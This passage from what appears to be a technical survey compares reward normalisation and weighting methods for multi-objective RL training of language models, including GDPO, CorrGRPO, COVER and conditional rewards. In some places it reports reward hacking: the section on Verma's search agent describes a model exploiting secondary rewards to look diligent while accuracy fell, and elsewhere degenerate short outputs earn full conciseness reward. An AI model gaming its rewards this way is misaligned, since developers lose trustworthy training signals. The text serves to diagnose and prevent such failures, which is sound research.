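Most of the fall under the combined reward therefore comes from training on several objectives. Conciseness is more likely than clarity to be the cause, since the model trained only on accuracy also learned to write clearly, almost as a by-product. The combined reward still raised accuracy far above its starting point, but the model lost part of what it had already learned and was about 18 percentage points less accurate than the model trained only on accuracy.

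Accuracy also fell on three larger models. It dropped from 67% to 51% on Qwen2.5-7B-Base and ended well below its starting value on Llama3.1-8B and Ministral-8B, which had already been trained to follow instructions. On Qwen3-8B-Base, accuracy rose from 31% to 80%. That model's answers shortened to about 650 tokens, while the other models' answers shrank to about 100. In a programming task, the share of working programs from a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 56.5% to 42.4% as the programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19.

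These falls rarely coincided with a negative covariance between the reward that fell and the combined score. One exception was an instruction-following task, where a helpfulness reward for longer answers had a negative covariance with the combined score on 42% of prompts. Helpfulness ended 0.04 below its starting value, only slightly more than the variation between runs. On MATH-500, the covariance of accuracy with the combined score was almost never negative, yet accuracy fell from about 50% to 36%. The ten-answer example above is possible in principle, but it isn't what usually happened in these experiments.

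Lu and Jiang's explanation is that the law covers only one step at a time. But if real updates behaved like the idealised ones, a positive covariance at every step would mean improvement at every step. They also measured covariance on training problems but accuracy on test problems. At 32 prompts per step, 315 steps cover the 300 training problems more than 30 times, so the model may have kept improving on those problems while getting worse on new ones.

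They also checked whether the objectives' gradients pointed in opposite directions. The gradients mostly didn't, and their similarity approached zero as training went on. This counts against a direct conflict like the one in the short-and-long example, at least on the training problems, although noise in the gradient estimates could hide a weak conflict.

Lu and Jiang offer a second theory for why interference depends on the model. If a certain condition holds, the slope of the combined score stays steep while the score is well below its maximum, so training doesn't stall at a mediocre solution. The condition is easier to satisfy if the model already gives the best answer a substantial probability, that answer has a high combined score, and the gradients from its individual tokens reinforce one another. A model that fails the condition may get stuck with answers that satisfy only the easy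 objectives. Even when the condition holds, it guarantees progress only on the combined score, which can rise while the score on one objective falls. These quantities require too much computation to measure in current language models, so nobody has verified that they differ between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as the theory requires.

### Raising a weight when the covariance is low

Lu and Jiang turned the covariance law into a method called COVER, for covariance-floor enforced reweighting. (An earlier version of their paper used the name CTWA.) The developer sets a target covariance for each objective, and the method raises an objective's weight whenever its covariance is below the target. After each training step, it does the following:

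1. For every prompt, it computes the covariance between each reward and the weight that the rollouts had in the update. This is the rollout's advantage, adjusted for how much the probabilities of its tokens have changed, with clipped tokens counted as zero.
2. It averages these covariances over the batch and updates a running average, in which the new batch counts for 10%.
3. It subtracts the running average from the target. If the result is negative, it uses zero.
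4. It multiplies the objective's weight by $e^{0.05\,\delta}$, where $\delta$ is the shortfall from step 3.

With a target of 0.15 and a running average of 0.10, the shortfall is 0.05 and the weight grows by 0.25% in one step. If that shortfall lasted for 100 steps, the weight would grow by 28%. Weights never go down, although an objective's share of the total falls when another weight rises. The method adds very little computation because it doesn't need a separate gradient for each objective.

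In single runs on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, accuracy fell by 4 points from its peak with COVER and by 14 with fixed equal weights. Averages over three runs, with different targets for accuracy, are less favourable:

| Target for accuracy | Accuracy's final share of the weights | Final accuracy | Fall from peak | Final conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fixed equal weights) | 33% | 35.8% | 14.9 points | 95.9% |
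| 0.15 | 38% | 35.1% | 16.5 points | 97.9% |
| 0.20 | 46% | 38.9% | 12.8 points | 94.6% |
| 0.30 | 61% | 38.3% | 11.7 points | 86.3% |
| 0.40 | 74% | 43.5% | 10.1 points | 85.9% |

COVER made no clear difference at the standard target of 0.15. Targets of 0.20 and above did reduce the fall, but they also made responses less concise. The covariance never reached these higher targets, so the weight on accuracy rose at every step, and COVER worked much like a schedule that steadily increases that weight.

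The best target also depends on the model. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a target of 0.10 reliably reduced the fall, while 0.40 increased it from 36 to 49 points over the first 210 steps. On a summarisation task, the summaries shrank to about four tokens and their coverage of the reference summary collapsed, with or without COVER. Coverage lost almost half its value within ten steps, while its share of the weights rose only from 33% to 35%.

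A low covariance can also mean nothing is left to learn. In a safety experiment, the harmlessness score was 0.999 before training and its covariance was close to zero. COVER raised the weight on harmlessness at every step, to almost seven times its starting value. This did no damage while the score hardly varied, but harmlessness would have had a very large weight if the score had started to vary.

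### What to log during training

The total reward can hide interference completely. In the ten-answer example, it rises while accuracy disappears. A developer therefore needs to plot each reward separately, preferably on test problems as well as training problems. It also helps to do a comparison run that trains on the hardest objective alone. Without that comparison, Lu and Jiang would have seen accuracy rise from 2% to 36% and might have considered the training a success.

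The developer should log the share of groups in which each reward varies, alongside that reward's average. Many training recipes discard groups in which every rollout has the same total reward, but the hard reward may still be constant within the remaining groups. For example, a group of wrong answers passes this filter if their lengths earn different rewards.

The covariance of each reward with the advantage can show a conflict before it appears in the curves. Averaging the covariance over a batch can hide the conflict, because positive and negative values cancel. In the instruction-following task, the helpfulness reward's average covariance was slightly positive, but it was negative on 42% of prompts. A positive covariance also doesn't rule out interference, as the drops in accuracy on MATH-500 show.

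Finally, averages can hide extreme cases. In the mathematics runs of Liu and colleagues, the average length reward stayed close to its maximum while the longest responses grew. In a batch of 512 prompts with 16 rollouts each, 40 overlong responses out of 8,192 lower the average by only about half a percentage point. The shortest responses need monitoring too, since a four-token summary can receive the maximum conciseness reward.

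## Normalising each reward separately

Separate normalisation gives each reward its own divisor, whereas joint normalisation divides every part of the advantage by the same standard deviation and so preserves any imbalance between the rewards. The best-known version of separate normalisation is GDPO, which Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA introduced in 2026.

### The three steps of GDPO

GDPO starts with one score per reward for every rollout and turns them into an advantage as follows.

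1. It standardises each reward within the group:

$$A_{k,i} = \frac{r_{k,i} - \mathrm{mean}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}{\mathrm{std}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}$$

2. It multiplies the results by the declared weights and adds them up:

$$A_i = w_1A_{1,i} + w_2A_{2,i} + \dots + w_nA_{n,i}$$

3. It standardises these sums over all the rollouts in the batch, with a small constant $\epsilon$ to avoid dividing by zero:

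$$\hat A_i = \frac{A_i - \mathrm{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\mathrm{std}_{\text{batch}}(A) + \epsilon}$$

The first step puts the rewards on a common scale. A reward that ranges from −3 to 3 no longer outweighs one that ranges from 0 to 1. If one rollout in sixteen earns a reward, that reward has the same variance within its group as one that half the rollouts earn.

The weights take effect only if the developer applies them in the second step. Multiplying a raw reward by 0.3 also multiplies its standard deviation by 0.3, so the division in the first step cancels the weight. A developer who switches from GRPO to GDPO and leaves the weights inside the reward functions will therefore lose their effect without noticing.

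The third step stops the advantages from growing with the number of rewards. The sum of $n$ uncorrelated normalised rewards with weights of 1 has variance $n$, so without this step four rewards would make the advantages twice as large as one reward would. The advantages in each group already average zero, so the step only divides the whole batch by one number. This doesn't change the balance between rewards or between prompts in the batch, but it changes the size of the advantages relative to the KL penalty. When Liu and colleagues left the step out, some training runs failed to converge.

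Ichihara and colleagues used the first two steps in MO-GRPO before GDPO. Liu and colleagues list implementations of GDPO for the training libraries TRL, verl and NeMo RL, and verl's documentation includes it among the library's built-in ways of computing advantages.

### The group of sixteen under separate normalisation

Consider again the 16 answers of which eight are short and wrong, one is long and correct, and seven are long and wrong. Brevity has a standard deviation of 0.5 in this group and correctness one of 0.242. With equal weights, the advantages before the batch step are:

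| Kind of answer | Number | Part from brevity | Part from correctness | Separate normalisation | Joint normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, wrong | 8 | +1.00 | −0.26 | +0.74 | +0.88 |
| Long, correct | 1 | −1.00 | +3.87 | +2.87 | +0.88 |
| Long, wrong | 7 | −1.00 | −0.26 | −1.26 | −1.13 |

The correct answer now gets almost four times the advantage of a short wrong one, whereas joint normalisation treated them alike. The advantage correlates at 0.61 with each reward, compared with 0.88 for brevity and 0.23 for correctness under joint normalisation.

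However, the eight short wrong answers still get a positive advantage. Together they receive +5.9, about twice as much as the correct answer, compared with eight times as much under joint normalisation. The update still trains the model to give short answers to a problem it has solved only with a long answer.

Earning reward $k$ raises a rollout's advantage by $w_k/\sigma_k$, where $\sigma_k$ is that reward's standard deviation in the group. In this group, being correct adds 4.1 and being short adds 2. The developer weighted the two rewards equally, so the difference comes only from how rare each one is. Suppose instead that eight answers are long and correct, one is short and wrong, and seven are long and wrong. Brevity is now the rarer reward, so the short wrong answer gets +2.87 and each correct answer gets only +0.74. Joint normalisation would have kept the two rewards equally weighted.

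At the start of the mathematics experiments described earlier, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B may well have earned the length reward less often than the correctness reward. Before training, it solved 29.8% of AIME problems but kept to the length limit in only 8.5% of its answers. In a group with those proportions, keeping to the limit raises an answer's normalised reward by 3.6, while being correct raises it by 2.2. Separate normalisation would then have strengthened the length reward at first on hard problems, which might be one reason correctness fell early under both methods.

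When two binary rewards are equally common in a group, separate normalisation gives a long correct answer and a short wrong one the same advantage, just as joint normalisation does. It also doesn't always prevent reward collapse. Liu and colleagues give the example of three rollouts that each have a total reward of 1, the first two from one reward and the third from the other. GDPO gives all three an advantage of zero, not the non-zero advantages they report, because the standardised scores are (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) for the first reward and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15) for the second, which add up to zero. The same happens in any group in which every rollout earns exactly one of two equally weighted binary rewards. With unequal weights, rollouts that earn different rewards would get different advantages.

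### Groups without a success

Separate normalisation can amplify a rare success on the hard reward. But if no rollout in a group earns that reward, the easy reward determines the whole advantage, as it would under joint normalisation.

After the first step, a reward has a variance of 1 in every group where it varies and 0 in every other group. With equal weights and uncorrelated rewards, its share of the variance in the batch therefore depends on how often it varies. For an easy reward with a 50% success rate and a hard one with a 2% success rate, the shares are:

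| Rollouts per group | Groups in which the easy reward varies | Groups in which the hard reward varies | Easy reward's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87.5% | 8% | 92% |
| 16 | nearly 100% | 28% | 78% |
| 64 | nearly 100% | 73% | 58% |

With 16 rollouts, the hard reward's share rises to 22%, about three times the 7% calculated for joint normalisation, but the easy reward still has nearly four fifths. With only four rollouts per group, as in the tool-calling experiments, a reward this rare would have very little influence.

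One remedy is to discard groups with no correct answer. *LightningRL* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains models that can write several tokens at once, using one reward for correctness and another for speed. It applies the same three steps as GDPO to groups of 32 rollouts, but keeps a prompt only if at least one rollout is correct and the rollouts differ enough in speed. According to the paper, speed would otherwise dominate the reward in groups of wrong answers, which often leads the model to exploit the reward. Without the filter, training was slower and eventually collapsed, although the experiment doesn't show which of the two conditions mattered more.

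The filter wastes many rollouts when successes are rare. At a 2% success rate, it would discard 72% of groups of 16, so a developer would need about 3.6 times as many rollouts to fill a batch. Prompts that the model never solves would also drop out of training, even if the model could have learned other objectives from them.

### Noise stretched to full size

Dividing by a reward's own standard deviation also enlarges meaningless differences. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on adjusting weights during training, illustrates this with four rollouts and two rewards. The first reward is almost constant, deviating randomly by −0.05 on one rollout and +0.05 on another. Its standard deviation is only 0.035, so standardising turns these deviations into −1.41 and +1.41.

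The second reward carries real information, and the rollout that earns it gets +1.73 while the others get −0.58. If that rollout also has the unlucky −0.05, its total is +0.32, which is less than the +0.84 of the rollout with the lucky +0.05. Joint normalisation ranks the two correctly in this example because the noise remains small compared with the real difference.

Earlier, separate normalisation helped a model choose among 50 options when one reward was far noisier than the others. The two results are compatible because separate normalisation shrinks a reward that varies widely and enlarges one that barely varies, whether the variation is noise or signal.

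Binary rewards can cause the same problem. If a language model acts as judge and wrongly fails one of 16 acceptable answers, that answer gets a normalised score of −3.87 for this reward. A real violation by one answer in 16 gets the same score, which a developer may want for a safety rule. The constant that implementations add to the divisor doesn't help, since it is usually far smaller than the noise.

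### GDPO on tool calling, mathematics and code

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO against ordinary GRPO on three kinds of task. The tool-calling runs mentioned earlier lasted 100 steps on 4,000 examples. The team also trained a larger Qwen2.5 model, again five times per method, and tested both models on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard:

| Model | Training | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
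|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | Joint normalisation | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| | Separate normalisation | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3 billion parameters | None | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| | Joint normalisation | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| | Separate normalisation | 40.87% | 82.23% |

Separate normalisation did better than joint normalisation on both measures, though the larger model's format score hardly changed. Its runs varied more in how long they took to learn the format. Part of the gain may come from removing the difference in range between the two rewards, but no run removed only that difference.

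Both rewards in the mathematics experiments were 0 or 1, so range played no role. The team trained two more models in the same way as DeepSeek-R1-1.5B. They tested all three by sampling 16 answers to each question, with a limit of 32,000 tokens per answer. The cells below give percentages before training, after training with joint normalisation and after training with separate normalisation. The last column gives the average of the published scores for five benchmarks.

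| Model | Accuracy on AIME | AIME answers over the length limit | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8 / 23.1 / 29.4 | 91.5 / 10.8 / 6.5 | 51.7 / 51.8 / 55.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4 / 50.2 / 53.1 | 85.6 / 2.1 / 0.2 | 68.0 / 68.3 / 68.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7 / 54.6 / 56.9 | 71.3 / 2.5 / 0.1 | 71.8 / 70.6 / 70.9 |

The clearest improvement was in length, with fewer answers exceeding the limit after separate normalisation than after joint normalisation in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Accuracy was higher in ten of the 15, lower in four and equal in one. It rose by an average of 3.2 percentage points for the smallest model but by less than one point for the other two. The mathematics results also rest on less evidence than the tool-calling results, because the team describes repeated runs only for tool calling.

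On AIME, all three models were less accurate after training with GDPO than before. The smallest model lost a negligible amount, but Qwen3-4B-Instruct lost almost seven points. Some loss is unsurprising, since the untrained models exceeded 4,000 tokens on most of these problems and the trained ones rarely did. A developer who values the two rewards equally might accept the loss. But GDPO with equal weights was the wrong objective for a developer who wants shorter answers only when accuracy does not fall, even though it lost less accuracy than GRPO.

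For programming, the team trained DeepSeek-R1-7B for 400 steps on 24,000 problems. One reward was the share of tests that a program passed, and another was a point for length that required passing all of them. Some runs added a third reward for code that ran without errors, even if it gave wrong results. Averaged over four benchmarks, the published results are:

| Rewards | Normalisation | Tests passed | Answers over the length limit | Programs with errors |
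|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 37.5% | 79.4% | 34.8% |
| Two | Joint | 60.9% | 12.3% | 21.0% |
| Two | Separate | 63.4% | 12.1% | 19.6% |
| Three | Joint | 61.9% | 15.5% | 14.2% |
| Three | Separate | 62.0% | 12.1% | 12.8% |

With two rewards, separate normalisation gave a higher pass rate than joint normalisation. With three, the pass rates were the same, but separate normalisation gave fewer overlong answers and fewer errors. Adding the third reward under separate normalisation cut errors by about seven points but lowered the pass rate by 1.4 points, whereas under joint normalisation the pass rate rose slightly. The pass rate may have fallen under separate normalisation because each reward that varies in a group gets equal weight, so a reward for merely running the code reduces the influence of the reward for passing the tests.

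### How GDPO fared in other groups' tests

Several groups have since compared joint and separate normalisation while testing methods of their own, and their results are more mixed.

In *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, Zhu, Su and Liu (2026) propose the first two steps of GDPO, without the batch step, under the name Multi-reward Normalization. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model to identify aircraft, flowers and cars in pictures, with one reward for format and one for the right label. Accuracy was 1.1, 2.1 and 0.4 percentage points higher than with joint normalisation when they trained all the parameters, and 0.7, 1.5 and 0.6 points higher when they trained only a small set of added parameters.

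He and colleagues repeated the tool-calling experiment with a newer version of the same benchmark. GDPO scored higher than GRPO with the 1.5-billion-parameter model (33.8% against 32.6%) but lower with the 3-billion-parameter one (35.6% against 36.3%). They averaged four evaluations, which reduces noise in the testing but not the variation between training runs, and that variation could easily produce a gap of 0.7 points. They also trained the smaller model to summarise Reddit posts, with a language model grading quality and conciseness out of 10. GDPO scored higher than GRPO on both quality (9.10 against 8.71) and conciseness (9.70 against 9.49).

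*RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026), an Apple paper on protecting the weakest objective, reports five runs of the tool-calling experiment with the original training recipe. On the three kinds of function call tested, GDPO averaged 71.9% and GRPO 70.4% with the smaller model. With the larger model, the scores were 80.7% and 80.3%, a gap no larger than the typical variation between runs, so GDPO's advantage on tool calling looks real for the smaller model but doubtful for the larger one.

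The same team's medical experiments are a harder test because they involve far more rewards. Each training question had 5 to 17 criteria for a good answer. GPT-4o-mini judged whether an answer met each criterion, and each judgement was a separate binary reward. The team trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes for 300 steps, with five runs per size, and tested them every 50 steps on the 5,000 questions of HealthBench, a medical benchmark with scores up to 1. For joint normalisation, they combined the criteria into one weighted score.

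| Model size | Joint, best checkpoint | Joint, final | Separate, best checkpoint | Separate, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.179 | 0.064 | 0.178 | 0.111 |
| 7 billion | 0.213 | 0.035 | 0.192 | 0.022 |
| 14 billion | 0.232 | 0.039 | 0.207 | 0.042 |

GDPO peaked lower than joint normalisation on the two larger models, then lost most of its score by the end of training. Joint normalisation declined just as badly, so the collapse isn't specific to GDPO. At 14 billion parameters, the final GDPO scores have a mean of 0.042 and a standard deviation of 0.084, which would result if four of the five runs had dropped to zero and the fifth had kept 0.21. Separate normalisation was evidently less stable here than in the mathematics runs.

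The placement of the weights may explain part of the decline. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, for example, and optional ones 0.3. In the runs in the table, the weights were applied before normalisation, so GDPO cancelled them and counted an optional criterion as much as an essential one. Montero and colleagues also did one run with the 7-billion-parameter model in which they applied the weights after normalisation. It finished at 0.213, its best score, while the five runs without effective weights finished at an average of 0.022, with a standard deviation of 0.026. This is only one run, though, and lost weights can't be the whole explanation, because joint normalisation kept the weights and still collapsed.

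### CorrGRPO changes only the divisor

CorrGRPO, which Hu and colleagues introduced in September 2026, takes a different route. As mentioned earlier, it only replaces the covariances in GRPO's divisor with correlations:

$$A_i = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,(r_{k,i} - \bar r_k)}{\sqrt{\sum_k\sum_j \rho_{kj}}}$$

Here $\rho_{kj}$ is the correlation between rewards $k$ and $j$ within the group, and the sums in the divisor include only rewards that vary within the group. A small constant again prevents division by zero. Each reward that varies adds 1 to the sum under the root, whatever its range, and each pair adds twice its correlation. If two rewards always agree, the sum is 4 and the divisor is 2, so counting the same reward twice doesn't double the advantage.

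Like any divisor common to a whole group, this one can't change the balance between rewards within the group. In the group of sixteen, the correlation between brevity and correctness is −0.26. The divisor is √(1 + 1 − 0.26 − 0.26) = 1.22, and the advantages are:

| Kind of answer | Joint normalisation | CorrGRPO | Separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, wrong | +0.88 | +0.36 | +0.74 |
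| Long, correct | +0.88 | +0.36 | +2.87 |
| Long, wrong | −1.13 | −0.46 | −1.26 |

CorrGRPO shrinks all of GRPO's advantages to 41% of their size, so the correct answer still has the same advantage as each of the eight short wrong ones. Hu and colleagues prove more generally that, at a given stage of training, the reward part of a group's update has the same direction under both methods and differs only in magnitude.

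The method can correct how much one group counts compared with another. In the programming experiments, the weights of the seven rewards ranged from 0.05 for correct format to 0.60 for passing all the tests. If half the programs in a group pass the tests and all the other scores are equal, GRPO gives advantages of ±1. It gives the same advantages if the programs differ only in format, again half and half, so a trivial difference in format affects training as much as the difference between a working program and a broken one. CorrGRPO gives ±0.30 in the first case and ±0.025 in the second, which preserves the 12 to 1 ratio of the weights.

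GDPO also preserves that ratio if it applies the weights after normalisation. If it applies them before, it treats the two groups alike. Any comparison between GDPO and a method that works on weighted rewards therefore depends on this order.

Hu and colleagues trained four Qwen2.5-Coder models on 2,641 programming problems and tested them on four benchmarks. The table gives the average percentage of problems that the models solved at the first attempt:

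| Model size | Before training | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.84 | 25.96 | 25.95 | 28.05 |
| 1.5 billion | 32.48 | 35.59 | 35.40 | 36.39 |
| 3 billion | 41.93 | 43.29 | 43.41 | 45.56 |
| 7 billion | 47.64 | 47.28 | 48.88 | 51.49 |

GDPO and GRPO were within 0.2 points of each other on the three smaller models, and GDPO was 1.6 points ahead on the largest. CorrGRPO had the best average at every size. Its biggest lead, mentioned earlier, was with the 7-billion-parameter model on problems of the kind used in training. That model solved 37 of 228 such problems when trained with GDPO and 36 when trained with GRPO.

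The way CorrGRPO treats minor rewards may explain this lead. The 7-billion-parameter model solved more problems after training with CorrGRPO than with GRPO, but fewer of its programs ran without errors (80.7% against 85.5%). With CorrGRPO, it seems to have learned more from the harder check and less from the easier one. The two smallest models are exceptions, because their programs also ran without errors more often after CorrGRPO.

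Simply leaving out the division by the standard deviation might have done as well as CorrGRPO. When only one reward varies in a group, CorrGRPO's divisor is 1, so the two methods are the same. When several uncorrelated rewards vary, the divisor is the square root of their number. The programming comparison has no run without the division, so it is unclear how much the correlations contribute.

CorrGRPO also does not correct for rewards whose ranges are unequal by accident. If one reward runs from 0 to 10 and another from 0 to 1, groups whose responses differ only in the first reward get advantages ten times as large as groups whose responses differ only in the second. GRPO would remove this difference. CorrGRPO therefore suits developers who have chosen ranges and weights deliberately.

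In other domains, the method was compared only with GRPO, and it mostly did better. Average tool-calling accuracy rose by 1.8 to 2.7 percentage points across three models. In another experiment, AI agents earned one point for completing a task and one for ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. A combined measure of both rose from 60.1% to 89.6% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 84.5% to 86.0% for a 7-billion-parameter one, but fell from 80.3% to 79.6% for Qwen3-8B.

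Combining the two methods did not help. Hu and colleagues kept the first two steps of GDPO and used correlations to compute the divisor in the batch step. The average score of the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 48.88% to 48.21%. In the batch step, the new divisor only scales every advantage in a batch by the same factor, so it can no longer change how much one group counts relative to another.

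## Fixed weights and conditional rewards

A developer who cares more about correctness than brevity can lower the weight on brevity. Liu and colleagues tested how well this works by training DeepSeek-R1-7B on their mathematics problems. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and tried four weights on the length reward. Before training, the model solved 55.4% of AIME problems and exceeded the 4,000-token limit in 85.6% of its answers. After training, the percentages were:

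| Weight on length | Joint: accuracy | Joint: over the limit | Separate: accuracy | Separate: over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2 | 2.1 | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 51.2 | 2.5 | 54.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 52.1 | 2.3 | 53.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.25 | 53.3 | 4.9 | 54.7 | 3.9 |

Halving the weight barely changed how often the model broke the limit. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect, and even then at least 95% of the answers stayed within 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues conclude that when one objective is much easier than another, the model often maximises the easy one whatever the weights.

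Under joint normalisation, accuracy rose with each reduction in weight, by 3.1 points in total, so the weight did have some influence on training. But AIME has only 30 problems and these appear to be single runs, so differences of a point or two mean little.

### Why a smaller weight can have so little effect

Under joint normalisation, a reward's influence depends on its weight multiplied by its standard deviation. In the earlier example, half the rollouts earn the easy reward and 2% earn the hard one, giving standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.14. If the hard reward has a weight of 1, the easy reward needs a weight of 0.14/0.5 = 0.28 for equal influence. With uncorrelated rewards, the easy reward's share of the advantage's variance is 93% at a weight of 1, 88% at 0.75, 76% at 0.5 and 44% at 0.25.

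These numbers only illustrate the principle and aren't fitted to the experiment, in which success rates differed between problems and changed during training. They also can't explain the results for GDPO, because it removes the difference in standard deviation before applying the weights. Under GDPO, a length weight of 0.5 leaves the length reward with 20% of the variance in a group where both rewards vary, yet the model still kept to the length limit almost perfectly.

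Groups in which only length varies probably matter more. Suppose all 16 answers to a problem are wrong and half of them are short. Under joint normalisation, the short ones get +1 and the long ones −1, whether the weight on length is 1, 0.25 or 0.01, because the weight cancels in the division. Under separate normalisation, the weight still scales the length signal, but correctness contributes nothing to offset it. A small weight may therefore slow the shift towards shorter answers without changing where the model ends up after 500 steps.

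Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* when they added a length term to the task reward. At every weight they tried, the model quickly shortened its answers and its task reward suffered.

### Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct

A conditional reward changes what earns the points. Liu and colleagues define it for any two rewards, where $r_k$ is the easier one, $r_l$ the more important one and $t$ a threshold:

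$$\tilde r_k = r_k\cdot\mathbf{1}[\,r_l \ge t\,]$$

The last factor is 1 if the more important reward reaches the threshold and 0 if it doesn't.

In the mathematics experiments, an answer earns the length point only if it is both correct and within the limit. With equal weights, a wrong answer scores 0 whatever its length, a correct answer over the limit scores 1, and a correct answer within the limit scores 2, so a correct answer always ranks above a wrong one.

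The table applies this to the group of 16 from earlier, using joint normalisation:

| Kind of answer | Number | Brevity weight 1 | Brevity weight 0.5 | Brevity weight 0.25 | Conditional brevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, wrong | 8 | +0.88 | +0.63 | +0.26 | −0.26 |
| Long, correct | 1 | +0.88 | +2.29 | +3.36 | +3.87 |
| Long, wrong | 7 | −1.13 | −1.04 | −0.77 | −0.26 |

Lowering the brevity weight greatly helps the correct answer, but the update still encourages the short wrong answers until the weight drops below 0.125. With the conditional reward, no answer in this group earns the brevity point, so the advantages are the same as for correctness alone. Normalising the two rewards separately gives the same result, because a reward that is 0 for every rollout adds nothing to the advantages.

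The conditional reward also can't work against correctness in the sense of the covariance law. If a share $p$ of the answers is correct and a share $q$ of the correct ones is short, the covariance of correctness with the total reward is $p(1-p)(1+q)$. This is never less than the $p(1-p)$ for correctness alone, whereas an ordinary brevity reward can lower the covariance below that value. But Lu and Jiang's experiments showed that a positive covariance doesn't guarantee that accuracy rises.

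The idea is older than GDPO. Liu and colleagues credit two papers from 2025, Laser and DLER, the latter by many of the same researchers. Li and colleagues list further examples, including a method by Arora and Zanette that subtracts a length penalty only from correct answers. *Think Right* (2025), which trains models to adapt the length of their reasoning to a task's difficulty, also gives its length reward only to correct answers. Kimi k1.5 was trained with a partial version, in which a wrong answer could lose points for being long but not gain any for being short, so a short wrong answer still scored higher than a long wrong one. When Li and colleagues tried this design, training collapsed.

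### Results with the conditional length reward

Liu and colleagues repeated the weight experiment with the conditional reward. The percentages on AIME were:

| Weight on conditional length | Joint: accuracy | Joint: over the limit | Separate: accuracy | Separate: over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.3 | 29.2 | 57.7 | 12.3 |
| 0.75 | 55.5 | 38.3 | 56.0 | 31.9 |
| 0.5 | 56.5 | 43.8 | 57.7 | 32.1 |
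| 0.25 | 56.8 | 51.2 | 57.7 | 32.8 |

With GDPO and a weight of 1, the conditional reward raised accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7% but also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% and the share of overlong answers from 2.1% to 29.2%. None of the eight runs with the ordinary length reward matched the untrained model's accuracy of 55.4%, but seven of the eight with the conditional reward exceeded it. The early fall in correctness during training was also much smaller with the conditional reward.

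The weights now had a more predictable effect, since each reduction led to more overlong answers. The increases were even under joint normalisation. Under separate normalisation, nearly all of the increase came between weights of 1 and 0.75, and the lower weights did not improve accuracy on AIME.

With the conditional reward, GRPO averaged between 70.0% and 70.5% over the five benchmarks at the three lower weights, compared with 67.9% to 68.8% with the ordinary reward. At a weight of 1, its average stayed at 68.3%. Liu and colleagues' conclusion that GRPO can't turn the looser limit into better accuracy is therefore true only at that weight. GDPO averaged between 70.3% and 71.2% with the conditional reward, so much of the benefit comes from the reward and less from the normalisation.

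Part of the gain may come from letting the model write longer answers. No run used an ordinary length reward with a weight small enough to let 12% of AIME answers exceed the limit, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the extra length. A run with an ordinary length reward weighted at 0.1 or less would help.

### A search agent that learned to look diligent

In the book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) also recommends making secondary rewards conditional on correctness. He trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. The main reward was F1, a score from 0 to 1 for the overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer. He added a reward for basing answers on the retrieved text and subtracted penalties for the number of searches, repeated searches and malformed commands.

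With a plain weighted sum, the training score rose to about 0.50 by step 1,000. Between steps 500 and 1,000, however, the share of held-out questions that the model answered exactly fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma then multiplied the sum of the secondary terms by a gate:

$$r = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\cdot r_{\text{secondary}}, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The gate is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. It therefore needs no threshold, and a nearly correct answer still earns some credit for good searching. Verma reports that the model stopped exploiting the secondary rewards and that a run without the gate did worse.

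Verma also tried four versions of a method he calls GDPO (Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization). He presents it as his own, distinct from NVIDIA's, but it also standardises each reward within the group before combining the results. The plain version failed, another was unstable, a third ran out of memory around step 213 without having learned anything, and the last had learned nothing by about step 250. Verma blames correlated rewards, whose separately normalised signals partly cancelled, and the equal variance of the rewards, which stopped correctness from dominating.

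These failures are weak evidence against separate normalisation. He gives no scores for the four runs, and the successful run he compares them with also used Clip-Cov, a technique that stops the model from becoming too predictable. The project was small and updated only a small set of added parameters. Two evaluations of its best model, each with 500 questions per dataset, also gave different scores, 30.8% and 23.1%. Equal variance is a concern, but a developer can give correctness a larger weight after normalisation. Separate normalisation can also be combined with conditional rewards, and Liu and colleagues got their best accuracy that way. The book's case for the gate is stronger, because it describes a concrete failure of the plain sum and is consistent with the mathematics results.

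### Groups without a success

If no answer in a group is correct, the conditional reward is 0 for every answer and the model learns nothing from the group. This is partly intended, since such groups would otherwise teach the model to give short, wrong answers. But a model that almost never answers correctly learns neither correctness nor brevity. Verma warns that a conditional reward can't help in this situation, and suggests fine-tuning on examples first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier tasks.

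Some rewards should be given even when the answer is wrong. For example, a program may be unable to read an answer in the wrong format, so the model has to learn the format before it can earn any other reward. *StructReward* (2026), a method for training models to reason about images, therefore always rewards correct format but rewards good intermediate steps only if the final answer is correct. Format is worth 0.10, correctness 0.25 and the steps 0.75, plus up to 15% of that amount for consistency. A wrong answer can thus earn at most 0.10 and a correct one always earns at least 0.25, even though the steps can be worth three times as much as correctness.

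### Rewards without a clear pass mark

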